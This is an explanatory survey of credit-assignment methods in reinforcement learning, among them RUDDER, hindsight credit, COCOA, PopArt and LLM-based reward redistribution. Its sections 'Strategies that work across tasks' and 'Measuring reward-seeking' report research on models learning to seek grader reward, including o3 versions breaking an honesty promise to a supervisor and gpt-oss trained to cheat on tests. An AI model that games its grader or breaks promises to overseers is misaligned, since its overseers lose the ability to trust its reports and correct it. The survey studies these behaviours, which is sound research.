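Suppose an office robot waters plants and sorts mail, and receives only its total score. A correctly sorted letter earns 1 point immediately, while a watered plant earns 1 point after 20 steps. If the robot waters a plant and sorts a letter two steps later, proximity discounting at γ = 0.9 credits the watering with 0.81 points for the letter and only 0.12 for the plant.

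If the robot would have sorted the letter anyway, this false credit cancels out over many episodes, like blame for a penalty the agent can't avoid. A baseline removes the part of it that the robot can predict. But the true credit has shrunk to an eighth, while the noise from nearby letters has barely shrunk.

Some of the credit that crosses between tasks is correct. If watering takes time the robot could have used to sort a letter, then watering did cause the loss of a point. So the robot can't ignore the mail when it decides whether to water the plants.

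Uniform credit adds the noise of every task to every action. If K tasks are independent and the result of each has variance σ², the variance of the total is

Var(G₁ + G₂ + … + G_K) = Kσ².

In the key-and-door task, the agent needed about 100 episodes to estimate the credit for taking the key to within 0.05 points. If the agent also does nine unrelated tasks in each episode, each with an even chance of earning 1 point, the variance of the reward rises from 0.25 to 2.5 and the agent needs about 1,000 episodes. With a separate reward for each task, 100 episodes would be enough for all ten. Combining the rewards therefore makes learning as slow as practising the ten tasks one after another for 100 episodes each.

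The variance grows even faster if the tasks tend to succeed and fail together, for example because the robot's battery is weak on some days. With a correlation of 0.2 between every pair of tasks, the total reward for ten tasks has 28 times the variance of the reward for one. If the robot can't see its battery level, the level is also a hidden context, so a baseline based on what the robot sees can't remove the extra noise.

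### Where an episode ends

Dividing experience into episodes limits this noise, because an action gets no credit for rewards in other episodes. But whoever sets the boundaries does part of the credit assignment before the agent starts learning, by deciding which rewards each action can get credit for.

If the robot's episodes end every evening and it gets the point for Monday's watering on Friday, watering never gets credit. Week-long episodes would fix this, but each would include five working days of mail and about five times as much noise from the mail task. To choose a good episode length, the designer has to know roughly how long an action's effects last.

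Natural boundaries between episodes can mislead too. For example, an animal's lifetime could be treated as an episode, with its number of offspring as the final score. *The Credit Assignment Problem* points out that this would leave out the effects of parenting and grandparenting, which can reduce an animal's number of offspring but help its descendants reproduce.

One of the essay's two ways to avoid fixed episodes is to try each policy for longer and longer periods, so that late effects eventually fall inside the trial. This works only if the environment keeps returning to the same states, so that the effects of earlier trials fade.

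The other, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed, is to let the agent decide when to evaluate itself. It compares its recent average reward with its lifetime average, and undoes its latest changes if the recent average is lower. The essay shows that this fails if we subtract the elapsed time from every reward. The best actions stay the same, but rewards keep getting worse, so the agent attributes the decline to its own changes and can't learn anything.

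The essay also considers using a model of where rewards come from. A company with low profits usually knows whether sales are weak or costs are high, and how much of the problem comes from the wider economy. It can divide the total among these causes before deciding which of its own choices to blame.

### Learning each task's share

*Credit assignment in multiple goal embodied visuomotor behavior* (Rothkopf and Ballard, 2010) showed that an agent can learn to divide up the total reward by itself. The agent has a separate module for each task. Each module receives only the information relevant to its task, such as the distance and direction of the nearest obstacle, and learns how valuable each action is for that task. The agent adds up the values from all active modules and usually chooses an action with a high total, so a benefit to one task can outweigh harm to another.

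Every module receives the same total reward, G. Module i keeps an estimate rᵢ of its own share and updates it at each step:

new rᵢ = (1 − β) rᵢ + β (G − sum of the other active modules' estimates)

Here β is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The expression in the second bracket is the total reward minus the other modules' estimated shares. Each module then uses its own estimate as the reward for one-step temporal-difference learning. The update divides the reward between tasks, and temporal-difference learning carries each share back to earlier actions.

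In one of the simulations, avoiding obstacles was worth 1 point, picking up litter 4 points and staying on a walkway 0.8 points. Suppose the agent always does the first two tasks together and earns 5 points. The same error is used to update both modules, so their estimates change by the same amount. If both estimates start at 0, they converge to 2.5, and longer training does not separate them.

Changing the combination of tasks solves the problem. Avoiding obstacles and picking up litter together earn 5 points, avoiding obstacles and staying on the walkway earn 1.8, and picking up litter and staying on the walkway earn 4.8. These totals are possible only if avoiding obstacles earns 1 point, picking up litter earns 4, and staying on the walkway earns 0.8. Rothkopf and Ballard therefore argue that varied combinations of tasks help learning, although researchers usually treat them as a complication.

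Even if the tasks always occur together, the agent sometimes picks up no litter, and it can learn from those moments that picking up litter is worth 4 points more than not picking it up. But it can't detect constant errors that cancel out across modules. If the obstacle module's estimate is always 0.1 too low and the litter module's is always 0.1 too high, every total is still correct.

A small constant like this can cause a large error in the values. Adding c points to every step's reward adds c/(1 − γ) to the value of every state, so at γ = 0.99 an error of 0.1 becomes an error of 10. The agent may still behave well on the original combination of tasks, but on a new combination the estimates no longer add up to the right total, so the modules have to learn their shares again.

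### Foraging and walking

Rothkopf and Ballard tested the method in two simulations. In the first, an agent on a 5-by-5 grid collected food and avoided a predator that moved towards the agent on every other step. Each episode lasted 50 steps and had three kinds of food, drawn at random from 15, and one predator, drawn from five. The agent earned 1 point for food and 0.5 for each step it wasn't caught.

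The modules' reward estimates approached the true values with learning rates from 0.01 to 0.2, but not with a rate of 0.5, at which the agent also earned less reward. This may be because four modules were active at a time. If each corrected half of the same error, the total correction would be twice the error, leaving an equally large error in the opposite direction.

A fixed learning rate can also cause a module to lose an accurate estimate when the agent combines it with modules that have hardly learned anything, because all of them get the same correction. The researchers also tried giving each module a learning rate that rose with the uncertainty of its estimate, and this version learned fastest.

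In the second simulation, a humanoid figure walked along a path in a three-dimensional virtual environment with 35 to 40 obstacles and about as many pieces of litter. Its tasks were to avoid obstacles, pick up litter and stay on the walkway, and each 325-step episode included two or three of them. The modules started with random reward estimates. Over 1,000 episodes, they learned good estimates of the true rewards and sensible ways to steer, even though they received only the total reward.

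The method assumes that the total reward is the sum of the modules' shares and that each module's inputs include whatever affects its share. It wouldn't work if the key and the door each had their own module, because neither produces any reward without the other and so there are no separate shares to learn. The researchers also designed the modules by hand, including each one's inputs.

### One network for many tasks

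When a network trains on one task at a time, it is clear which task each reward came from. But the tasks change the same parameters, and values that suit one task may not suit another.

The most obvious difference between tasks is reward scale. Suppose one game gives rewards of up to 1 point and another gives up to 1,000. A policy gradient changes the network in proportion to credit, so a comparable mistake has 1,000 times as much effect in the second game. For a value network that minimizes squared error, the loss is a million times larger. Limiting every reward to at most 1 point would prevent this, but the agent could not then distinguish a 1-point reward from a 1,000-point reward.

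A method called PopArt instead tracks the average and standard deviation of each task's returns, and uses them to rescale the returns that the value network is trained on. Whenever the average or standard deviation changes, PopArt also adjusts the network's last layer so that its predictions in points stay the same. For example, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, an output of 0.5 means 110 points. If the standard deviation rises to 40, PopArt changes the output to 0.25, which still means 110. In 2018, Matteo Hessel and colleagues at DeepMind used PopArt to train a single network on 57 Atari games, and its median score was above human level. GRPO also rescales rewards, using the standard deviation within each group of answers.

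Rescaling rewards doesn't correct for differences in answer length. If half of a language model's training answers have 100 tokens and the other half have 10,000, the long answers contain 99% of the tokens. Tasks with long answers then dominate training if the loss is averaged over all tokens. GRPO's original formula averages within each answer first, which gives tasks with short and long answers equal weight.

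Tasks can also require different horizons. A task with rewards 1,000 steps away may need γ = 0.999 instead of 0.99. If the noise at each step is independent, the higher γ makes the variance of a long return ten times as large. Sharing that γ with a task whose rewards arrive within a few steps would add much more noise to its returns for almost no benefit. The program can give each task its own γ, as long as the value network's input identifies the task.

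Finally, some tasks may be too hard to provide any signal. *Maco-RL* (2026) trained language-model agents on a mixture of tasks, including 3,096 problems that required adding a feature to software. The agent failed all eight trial attempts at 2,559 of these problems, or 83%. It could probably solve some of them occasionally, since a model that succeeds 5% of the time will fail eight times in a row about two-thirds of the time. But under GRPO, the agent learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails.

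The researchers compared ordinary sampling with a method that balances efficient training against attempts at harder problems. They tested the agent on a benchmark called FeatureBench:

| Training step | Score, ordinary sampling | Score, balanced sampling | Newly solved problems, ordinary | Newly solved problems, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32.6 | 39.9 | 8 | 1 |
| 15 | 36.8 | 41.9 | 20 | 6 |
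| 25 | 39.8 | 42.9 | 33 | 15 |

Balanced sampling gave higher scores even though the agent solved fewer new training problems. This suggests that the agent learned more from practising problems it could already solve some of the time than from searching for rare first successes. The gap narrowed from 7.3 points at step 5 to 3.1 at step 25, so balanced sampling may mainly speed up learning.

### Changing one decision without the others

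A new task often differs from an old one in only one decision. Suppose an agent has learned to take a key, carry it to a door and pull the door open. In the new task, the door has to be pushed, so the agent should change only its last action.

When the task changes, uniform credit at first penalizes every action in the episode. Before the change, the agent expects 1 point from every state along its route. When it pulls the new door and gets nothing, every action, including taking the key, gets a credit of 0 − 1 = −1. A perfect baseline for the old task doesn't prevent this, because the outcome differs from the prediction only at the end. With one-step temporal-difference learning, the prediction error is 0 until the last action, where it is −1, so only the estimate for pulling the door changes in that episode.

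*Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) turns this idea into a formal test. A learning rule passes if the feedback for one decision contains no information about the feedback for another, beyond what they already shared before the update. The researchers proved that certain one-step methods that learn action values pass as long as the agent never returns to the same decision within an episode, but no policy-gradient method passes.

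Policy gradients fail even with one-step errors, because the probabilities of the actions in a state must add up to 1. Making the agent less likely to pull the door makes the other actions more likely. An action-value method can lower its estimate for pulling without changing its estimate for pushing.

In experiments on tasks where only a few decisions had to change, the one-step action-value methods needed less experience than policy gradients. But a method that passes the test can still change its estimates for earlier decisions. Once its estimate for pulling falls, updates in later episodes also lower its estimate for taking the key. This usually does little harm, because leaving the key is still worth nothing. A bigger problem is that the guarantee holds only if each decision can be adjusted separately. When one neural network makes all the decisions, correcting the estimate for the door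 can also change the estimate for the key.

Researchers had already debated much the same choice for classifier systems, programs made of many small rules, which John Holland began developing in the 1970s. *The Credit Assignment Problem* describes a scheme called the bucket brigade, in which rules passed reward back to the rules that had activated them. This kept credit local, but rules could collect reward by activating useful rules without contributing anything. Other researchers stopped crediting individual rules and judged whole sets by their overall results, which is closer to uniform credit.

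### Strategies that work across tasks

Sharing a network can help when tasks have something in common, because practice on one task then improves performance on others. But it also favours any strategy that earns reward in many tasks, whether or not the designers wanted it. One such strategy is reward-seeking, where a model predicts what its grader (the program that scores its answers) will reward and does that.

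A simplified calculation shows how the variety of training environments could matter. Suppose each environment has a specialized strategy that works only there, while reward-seeking works equally well in all of them but starts with 1/100 the weight of each specialized strategy. Each round of training in an environment doubles the weight of every strategy that works there. Training lasts 12 rounds in total.

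| Environments | Rounds in each | Growth of each specialized strategy | Growth of reward-seeking | Reward-seeking compared with a specialized strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 4,096 times | 4,096 times | 0.01 times as common |
| 2 | 6 | 64 times | 4,096 times | 0.64 times |
| 3 | 4 | 16 times | 4,096 times | 2.6 times |
| 12 | 1 | 2 times | 4,096 times | 20 times |

Reward-seeking wins in the last two rows because the model practices it in every round, while it practices each specialized strategy in only one environment. This depends on practice carrying over completely between environments. Reward-seeking would stay 100 times rarer in every row if the model had to learn it separately in each environment.

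*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a more detailed toy model, and offers it as a hypothesis about real training. In that model, reward-seeking can start out rarer and still dominate if training is varied enough. On a log-log plot of training variety against initial rarity, the boundary between where reward-seeking dominates and where it doesn't is roughly a straight line, so the variety needed grows roughly as a power of the initial rarity.

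*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a general mathematical framework for describing which training pressures make a model's trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. The researchers checked the framework against real training runs, but this prediction is derived from the framework.

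Researchers have also measured how traits spread in simpler cases. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which biologists developed to study evolution. If training changes only how common each answer is, the equation says that

change in a trait's frequency = covariance of trait and reward / average reward,

assuming that each answer becomes more common in proportion to its reward. Suppose 20% of a model's answers contain a joke. These answers are right 60% of the time and the others 50%. The covariance is 0.016 and the average reward is 0.52, so the share of answers with jokes rises by 0.016/0.52, or about 3 percentage points, to 23%.

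The researchers first tested this on a small policy trained with GRPO, in which each action had a quality that determined its reward and a trait that didn't affect it. The trait became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and less common when the correlation was negative. A trait that no action had couldn't spread, however useful it might have been. The researchers then tested how accurately the equation tracked traits in small language models.

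In this toy policy, better credit assignment wouldn't stop the trait from spreading, because the trait and the quality belong to the same action, and that action does earn more reward. Nor would it stop reward-seeking from spreading whenever the grader rewards what the designers wanted, because the model earns full reward whether it aims for the reward or for what they wanted.

### Measuring reward-seeking

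Because the two motives lead to the same behaviour in training, researchers need to separate them in a test. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, did this by changing what models believed about their graders:

1. They made two copies of a model.
2. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences.
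3. They gave both copies the same tasks and counted how often each followed the grader's supposed preference.

The documents had to describe both authorities' preferences, because in early experiments that described only one, the models assumed that others shared it. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a certain style and concluded that the leadership favoured it too.

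To check the method, the researchers trained three models, one to please the grader, one users and one OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest but could complete a programming task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did so.

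| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | about 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | about 68 |

The late version was far more sensitive to what it believed about the grader. Before reading the documents, the earlier version broke the promise much more often than it did in either condition. The researchers suspect that documents about honesty made both versions more honest overall, so the gap between the two conditions is more informative than either percentage alone.

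Across 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions also followed the grader's supposed style more often when it conflicted with the preferences of users or OpenAI's leadership. Their behavior changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. In a separate experiment, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

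These experiments measured reward-seeking directly, but they didn't test the prediction about variety, because the later versions of o3 had just had more training. A direct test would train two models with the same amount of computation, one on a few environments and one on many, and compare how strongly they respond to beliefs about the grader. Højmark and colleagues expect further training to increase reward-seeking because seeking reward is a general strategy that scores well in many environments, but they didn't test this explanation.

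The increase may not happen in every model. In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect.

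## Estimating what an action contributed

Discounting by closeness in time and giving every action the final result are fixed rules that don't depend on what an action did. Other methods estimate each action's contribution from data. They can assign credit with much less noise, but each needs an extra model, and errors in that model cause errors in the credit.

### Predicting the return during the episode

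RUDDER, the method that Arjona-Medina and colleagues developed for delayed rewards, turns credit assignment into a prediction problem:

1. The program stores completed episodes.
2. A recurrent network, which reads a sequence step by step and keeps a memory of it, learns to predict the final return from the steps so far.
3. Each step gets a new reward, equal to the prediction after the step minus the prediction before it.
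4. An ordinary method such as PPO trains the agent on the new rewards.

Pignatelli and colleagues add that the program stores only episodes with delayed rewards and trains the network most on those it currently predicts badly.

In the key-and-door task, a well-trained network predicts 0.5 once a random agent has the key, and 0 if the agent leaves it:

| Episode | Prediction after steps 1–9 | Prediction after step 10 | New reward, step 1 | New reward, steps 2–9 | New reward, step 10 |
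|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes key, tries door | 0.5 | 1 | +0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Takes key, walks away | 0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Leaves key | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Predictions start from 0, so the new rewards in each episode add up to the original reward. Taking the key now brings a reward of 0.5 immediately, and the new rewards after it average 0, so the agent can judge the action by its immediate reward alone. Subtracting the average new reward at step 1, which is 0.25, gives taking the key a credit of +0.25 every time. When credit was based on the final result, it was +0.75 or −0.25, depending on what the agent later did at the door.

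Arjona-Medina and colleagues proved that moving reward around within an episode leaves the best policy unchanged, as long as the total stays the same. Poor predictions therefore slow learning without changing which policy is best, though the proof doesn't guarantee that the agent will find it.

The state at step 10 already shows whether the agent has the key, so the network could predict the result from the last step alone. All the credit would then go to the door. The researchers call this the explaining-away problem. They address it by feeding the network the differences between consecutive steps instead of the full states. The key then appears in the input only when the agent picks it up, so the network has to store that information.

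RUDDER also credits actions for chance events. Suppose that between steps 5 and 6, a thief steals the key half the time. The prediction rises from 0.25 to 0.5 if the agent still has the key and falls to 0 if it doesn't, so the new reward at step 6 is +0.25 or −0.25 whatever the agent does there. A baseline that depends on the state removes this error, because the state includes whether the agent still has the key.

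On artificial tasks with delayed rewards, RUDDER learned significantly faster than methods that wait for the full return, and exponentially faster than TD(λ) and tree search. On Atari games, adding it to PPO raised scores, most clearly in games with delayed rewards.

A recent test by someone outside the RUDDER group was less favourable to RUDDER. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (Selvakumar, 2026) compared it with Selvakumar's own method on a task in which an agent decides whether to repair a watch and learns the result 50 steps later. Selvakumar's method needs no neural network. It counts how often each part of the state changes after each action, uses a statistical test to find the parts that the action controls, and credits only the decisions that affect them. Over 20 runs, it needed an average of 1,532 episodes to make about 95% of decisions correctly, compared with 3,327 for RUDDER.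 The task suits this method because the state is small and fully visible. For language-model agents, Selvakumar had to replace the statistical test with a rule of thumb that picks out tool calls that change something.

### How much likelier was the action, given the outcome?

RUDDER looks forward from each step to the result. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, start from the result and look back. Their method compares how likely an action was once the outcome is known with how likely it was under the policy:

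ratio = P(action | state, outcome) / P(action | state) = P(outcome | state, action) / P(outcome | state).

The two fractions are equal by Bayes' rule. A ratio of 1 means the action made no difference to the outcome, and a ratio above 1 means it made the outcome more likely.

The agent takes the key in every successful episode and in half of all episodes, so the ratio is 1/0.5 = 2. The probability of success is 0.5 after taking the key and 0.25 overall, which also gives 2. A left turn at step 5 is as common in successful episodes as in others, so its ratio is 1.

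The credit for a later reward is (ratio − 1) × reward. In a successful episode, this gives +1 for taking the key, −1 for leaving it and 0 for either turn at step 5. A quarter of episodes succeed, so the averages over all episodes are +0.25, −0.25 and 0, which match the true advantages.

One episode therefore provides credit for every available action, including those the agent didn't take. More importantly, irrelevant actions get exactly 0 each time instead of noise that averages out. With 998 irrelevant steps, uniform credit without a baseline needed 1,999 episodes to reduce the noise to the size of the signal. With exact ratios, 3 episodes would be enough for any number of irrelevant steps.

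In practice, the agent has to learn the ratios, which it does by training a classifier to predict which action it took, given the state at the time and the outcome. Harutyunyan and colleagues expect predicting the action to be easier than predicting the future, because there are usually far fewer possible actions than possible states.

The outcome can be a later state or the total return. Using the return is simpler and removes the need for a value function. The credit for the action taken is then (1 − 1/ratio) × return. But the proof for this version assumes that every possible return could have followed every action, which is false for the key. An agent that leaves the key never gets a return of 1, so leaving it gets a credit of 0 instead of −0.25. This makes the average update in favour of taking the key half as large as it should be.

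Harutyunyan and colleagues tested both versions on three small tasks, with 100 runs each:

- **A shortcut:** At each point on a chain, the agent could continue or jump straight to the goal. The state version learned to jump sooner than ordinary policy gradients did.
- **A delayed effect:** The agent made one choice, then passed through states that looked the same whatever it had chosen. Bootstrapping failed here, because it averaged over situations that looked identical. Waiting for the full return worked, but it suffered when the states in between gave random rewards. The state version coped best with this noise. The return version did no better than the full return, because it had to learn the distribution of the noise.
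- **Two similar options:** Each action usually led to its own state, and the two states gave overlapping random rewards. Both versions beat ordinary policy gradients. When the researchers hid which state the agent had reached, only the return version still helped.

They left open whether the method works with large neural networks. One difficulty is that the return version divides by a learned probability. If the policy chooses an action half the time and its true hindsight probability is 0.05, the return is multiplied by 1 − 0.5/0.05 = −9. If the classifier estimates 0.01 instead, the multiplier is −49. *Hindsight-DICE* (2023) tries to make this estimate more stable.

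The classifier also goes out of date as the policy changes. Suppose the agent used to turn left half the time and now does so 90% of the time, but the classifier still gives each turn a probability of 0.5. The left turn then has a ratio of 0.5/0.9 and gets a credit of −0.44 per point of reward, while the right turn has a ratio of 0.5/0.1 and gets +4. Training then pushes the agent back towards turning left half the time, even though the choice of turn doesn't affect the reward.

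### Crediting rewards instead of states

A later state often contains traces of everything the agent did, which can make the hindsight ratio useless. Meulemans, Schug and colleagues (2023) proved in *Would I have gotten that reward?* that if every sequence of actions leads to a different state, the state version is no better than REINFORCE. Every earlier action was needed to reach that exact state, so every action gets credit, even if the agent would have earned the same reward in a slightly different state.

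COCOA (counterfactual contribution analysis) estimates whether the agent would still have received the reward if it had acted differently. It uses the same ratio minus 1, but takes the outcome to be the reward itself or the object that provides it.

Suppose an apple at step 5 gives 5 points on a coin flip, whether or not the agent has the key. The state at that step shows whether the agent has the key, so the state version credits taking the key with +5 for the apple in episodes with the key and −5 in episodes without it. These errors cancel on average but obscure the signal from the door. COCOA uses the probability that the agent took the key, given that it received 5 points. That probability is 1/2, the same as under the policy, so the apple adds nothing to the credit for taking the key.

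Meulemans and colleagues tested this on a one-dimensional version of Key-to-Door with randomly valued apples along the way. At a distance of 100 steps, they first gave each method the exact quantities it would normally have to learn. COCOA learned to take the key almost immediately. The state version did barely better than REINFORCE, and neither learned to take the key consistently in the time available. A method that used perfect values for each action did as well as COCOA. When neural networks had to learn these quantities, COCOA outperformed every other method.

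As the distance between the key and the door grew, all the other methods opened the door less often within a fixed number of episodes. COCOA's performance and the signal-to-noise ratio of its updates stayed roughly stable. A value function has to predict the total reward, which gets harder with every extra apple. COCOA learns how the key affects the door separately from how it affects apples, so extra apples don't make the effect on the door harder to learn.

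This also helps when several tasks share a total reward. In another experiment, the agent made decisions in several contexts and received the reward for each later, mixed in with the others. COCOA learned that a decision in one context did not affect rewards in another. Unlike an agent that receives only the total, it could use the separate rewards as they arrived.

COCOA works less well when two different things give the same reward. Suppose that opening the door gives 1 point and that each of steps 2 to 9 also gives 1 point on a coin flip. An agent that takes the key receives 4.5 one-point rewards on average, and an agent that chooses at random receives 4.25. The probability that the agent took the key, given a one-point reward, is therefore only 53%. The classifier has to distinguish 53% from 50%, instead of 100% from 50%. In the experiments, the version that used the size of the reward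 did noticeably worse in this situation. A second version, which learned features of the object that gave the reward, still worked well.

Both versions give unbiased updates only if the classifier is accurate. The classifier has to learn from the current policy's experience, and the version based on reward size can use only the moments with a reward, so it may have very little data when rewards are rare. Meulemans and colleagues reduce the problem of outdated ratios by giving the classifier the policy's current preferences as an input. They also found that COCOA kept a better signal-to-noise ratio than the other methods even when its ratios were substantially biased.

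### Separating skill from luck

COCOA ignores random rewards that an action can't affect, but it doesn't remove luck from a reward that the action does affect. If the lock on the door sometimes jams, the key's credit still depends on whether the lock jammed this time.

Mesnard and colleagues deal with this by including information from the future in the baseline. In their soccer example, the baseline would include how good Alice's teammate turned out to be, so Alice would get no credit for winning with an excellent one. The information must not reveal anything about the action itself, or the baseline would remove some of the action's real credit.

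Suppose the lock jams half the time and a light later shows whether it jammed, even if the agent never tried the door. For an agent with the key, the ordinary baseline is 0.25, so the credit for trying the door is +0.75 or −0.25. If the baseline takes the light into account, it is 0.5 when the lock worked and 0 when it jammed, so the credit is +0.5 or 0. The average credit is still +0.25, but the variance falls from 0.25 to 0.06.

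Li and colleagues, in Elias Bareinboim's research group, go further and replay the episode with different actions. In one of their examples, a coin flip adds 0 or 100 points and the agent's action adds 0 or 1. Measuring the action's effect to within 0.1 points would take about a million ordinary episodes. If the program could replay an episode with the same coin result and only the action changed, one comparison would show that the effect is exactly 1 point.

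Their practical algorithm is more limited because it reuses the original luck only while the replay matches the recorded states and actions. When they differ, it draws new luck. In the coin example, changing the action would therefore mean flipping the coin again. The algorithm helps most when a few actions change and most of the episode stays the same.

Their main example has two branches, and the agent's first action chooses between them. On the skill branch, the right last action earns 1 point and the wrong one earns 0. On the luck branch, a coin flip decides whether the reward is 0 or 1, whatever the agent does last. The table shows the credits for an agent that chooses at random. As in the earlier key-and-door example, the Shapley credits use random behaviour as the baseline.

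| Episode | Advantage, first action | Advantage, last action | Shapley credit, first action | Shapley credit, last action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill branch, right last action | 0 | +0.5 | +0.125 | +0.375 |
| Skill branch, wrong last action | 0 | −0.5 | −0.125 | −0.375 |
| Luck branch, averaged over the coin flip | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ordinary advantage correctly gives no credit to the last action on the luck branch. According to Li and colleagues, none of the other existing methods they tested did this. But they fault the advantage for giving zero credit to the first action in a successful skill episode, even though choosing the luck branch would have replaced a certain win with a coin flip.

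But 0 is the right answer if credit means how much an action helps an agent that keeps acting as it does now. Both branches are worth 0.5 to a random agent. Once the agent chooses the right last action 90% of the time, the advantage of choosing the skill branch rises to +0.2. The Shapley credit for choosing the skill branch also averages 0 for the random agent, because +0.125 and −0.125 are equally likely. Li and colleagues prove that their credits give the same average policy-gradient update as the total return, so the two approaches differ only in how they credit actions in individual episodes.

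The practical benefit is therefore less noise. In a 100-step version of the task, several existing methods matched or beat theirs when the rewards had no added noise. When every reward had added noise with a standard deviation of 3, their method beat all the others, including RUDDER, COCOA and both hindsight versions. It replayed each episode once, which doubled the simulation per episode, but it learned in at most a quarter as many episodes.

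Another test used a chain of 5 to 25 choices that all had to be right. A wrong choice ended the episode with an immediate reward worth about half as much as finishing. Every run started with one successful episode in memory, so exploration was not the obstacle. All the other methods had collapsed by a length of 15, but this one continued to learn when combined with more frequent replay of important episodes. However, it used 16 simulated replays per episode and was no more efficient when total simulation was counted. It also requires a simulator that can return to earlier states.

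### Asking a language model for an explanation

The methods so far learn what matters from the agent's own experience. Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee (2026), in *Beyond Temporal Proximity*, use a language model that already knows a lot about the world. They call it an explanatory world model:

1. The agent finishes an episode or part of one.
2. The language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in their experiments, reads the record. For each outcome, it lists the earlier events that explain it and gives each a weight between 0 and 1.
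3. The program drops events with low weights and rescales the rest to add up to 1.
4. It moves the reward to those events in proportion to their weights. It can then repeat the process, passing each event's share on to the events that explain it.
5. An ordinary method trains the agent on the new rewards.

These weights, rather than discounting, determine which events get the reward, although the training method may still discount afterwards. The total reward stays the same, and one call to the language model covers the whole episode. The explanations don't depend on the size of the rewards, so the program can reuse them if the designers change what they reward.

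Suppose the reward in the key-and-door task arrives just after step 10 and the model gives equal weight to taking the key and trying the door. Each action gets 0.5, as with RUDDER in a successful episode. In a second round, the model might attribute opening the door to taking the key. The published algorithm would then pass all of the door's share to the key. Most training methods count only rewards that come after an action, so the agent would have no reason to try the door. Keeping the total reward constant doesn't prevent this. The main experiments in Crafter avoided the problem by using a single round.

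Crafter is a survival game in which the agent gathers materials and makes tools. The researchers held back the rewards for these achievements until the end of each episode. They compared their explanation method with PPO and with LaRe, which uses a language model to help build a new reward function. PPO performed about as well as random play. The explanation method beat LaRe at every episode length from 150 to 1,000 steps, and scored about twice as high at 1,000.

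In WordCraft, the agent combines items to create new ones. All the methods solved the task when it needed two combinations. When it needed three, the explanation method nearly matched a version that was given the true recipes, while LaRe barely learned and PPO did little better than random. WordCraft is based on *Little Alchemy 2*, a published game, so the language model may have already learned many of the recipes.

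The evidence from recommendation systems is harder to interpret:

- **Learning from records:** On KuaiRand, a set of video-watching records, the best version improved a standard measure of how well the system separates liked from skipped videos by 2 percentage points. LaRe produced larger average changes in the measures of ranking.
- **Simulated users:** In a simulation based on the same data, the average return rose from 3.8 to 13.2. This gain came from a rule that blocked videos too similar to earlier ones, and redistributing rewards had no part in it. The average reward per video actually fell slightly, but sessions lasted 30 videos instead of about 8.
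- **A streaming service:** A trained recommender reproduced 3.75 times as many of the recommendations in past records as its starting model. This was a test on old data, so it doesn't show how users would respond to the new recommendations.

The method depends heavily on the language model's knowledge. Performance fell when Corcoll and colleagues replaced film titles with anonymous labels. On KuaiRand with anonymous videos, the method did worse than training on the immediate reward for each recommendation. The researchers did not compare it with RUDDER, hindsight credit or COCOA.

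### Comparing the methods

| Method | Extra model | Extra computation | If the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| RUDDER | Network that predicts the return | Training on stored episodes | Slower learning, but the same best policy |
| Hindsight credit | Classifier for past actions, given a later state or the return | Up to one estimate for each action and later reward | Biased updates |
| COCOA | Classifier for past actions, given a reward | Up to one estimate for each action and later reward | Biased updates |
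| Counterfactual replay | Simulator that can return to earlier states | At least one extra simulated episode per episode | Credit reflects the simulator's errors |
| Explanations | Language model with relevant knowledge | One model call per episode | Reward goes to the wrong actions |

All these methods can carry credit across long delays, but they differ in how they handle other problems:

| Method | Irrelevant actions | Luck | Hidden context |
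|---|---|---|---|
| RUDDER | Yes | Only with a good baseline | Only if the episode reveals it |
| Hindsight credit, using states | Only if later states keep no trace of them | Partly | Only if a later state reveals it |
| COCOA | Yes | Ignores unrelated random rewards | Not designed for it |
| Counterfactual replay | Yes | Yes, while the replay matches the record | Only if the simulator restores it |
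| Explanations | Yes, if the language model recognizes them | Untested | Only if the record reveals it |

The agent can't use any of them to identify which hidden context it is in when it has to act. It needs memory or better observations to do that.

It is hard to say which method is best, because the researchers who compared them were testing their own methods, on tasks that tend to expose the weaknesses of earlier ones. COCOA's apple task was hard for hindsight credit based on states, and the skill-and-luck task with noisy rewards was hard for COCOA. Most of the tests used environments small enough for the researchers to calculate the correct credit. This makes errors easy to measure, but the results are weak evidence of how the methods would do on a language-model agent's 100,000-token task.

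### When the simple rules are good enough

Noise averages out with more episodes, but bias doesn't. Suppose a learned model's credit for the key is always wrong by exactly 0.05. In the original key-and-door task, averaging the actual results matches that accuracy after 100 episodes and then surpasses it. With the 5-point distracting rewards from the earlier example, matching it takes about 20,000 episodes.

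Whether 20,000 episodes is a lot depends on how hard they are to generate. AlphaGo played that many games in less than 25 minutes during policy training. For an agent that can generate episodes this quickly, a learned credit model may only add another source of error. The comparison somewhat favors the simple rule, because the agent's policy changes during training and old episodes gradually become less useful.

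When simulation takes little compute, an algorithm can also measure credit directly. Tree search does this by comparing moves, and VinePPO does it by restarting an answer from intermediate points. If the value function is already accurate, the ordinary advantage may be enough. In the Key-to-Door experiment, perfect action values worked as well as perfect COCOA ratios.

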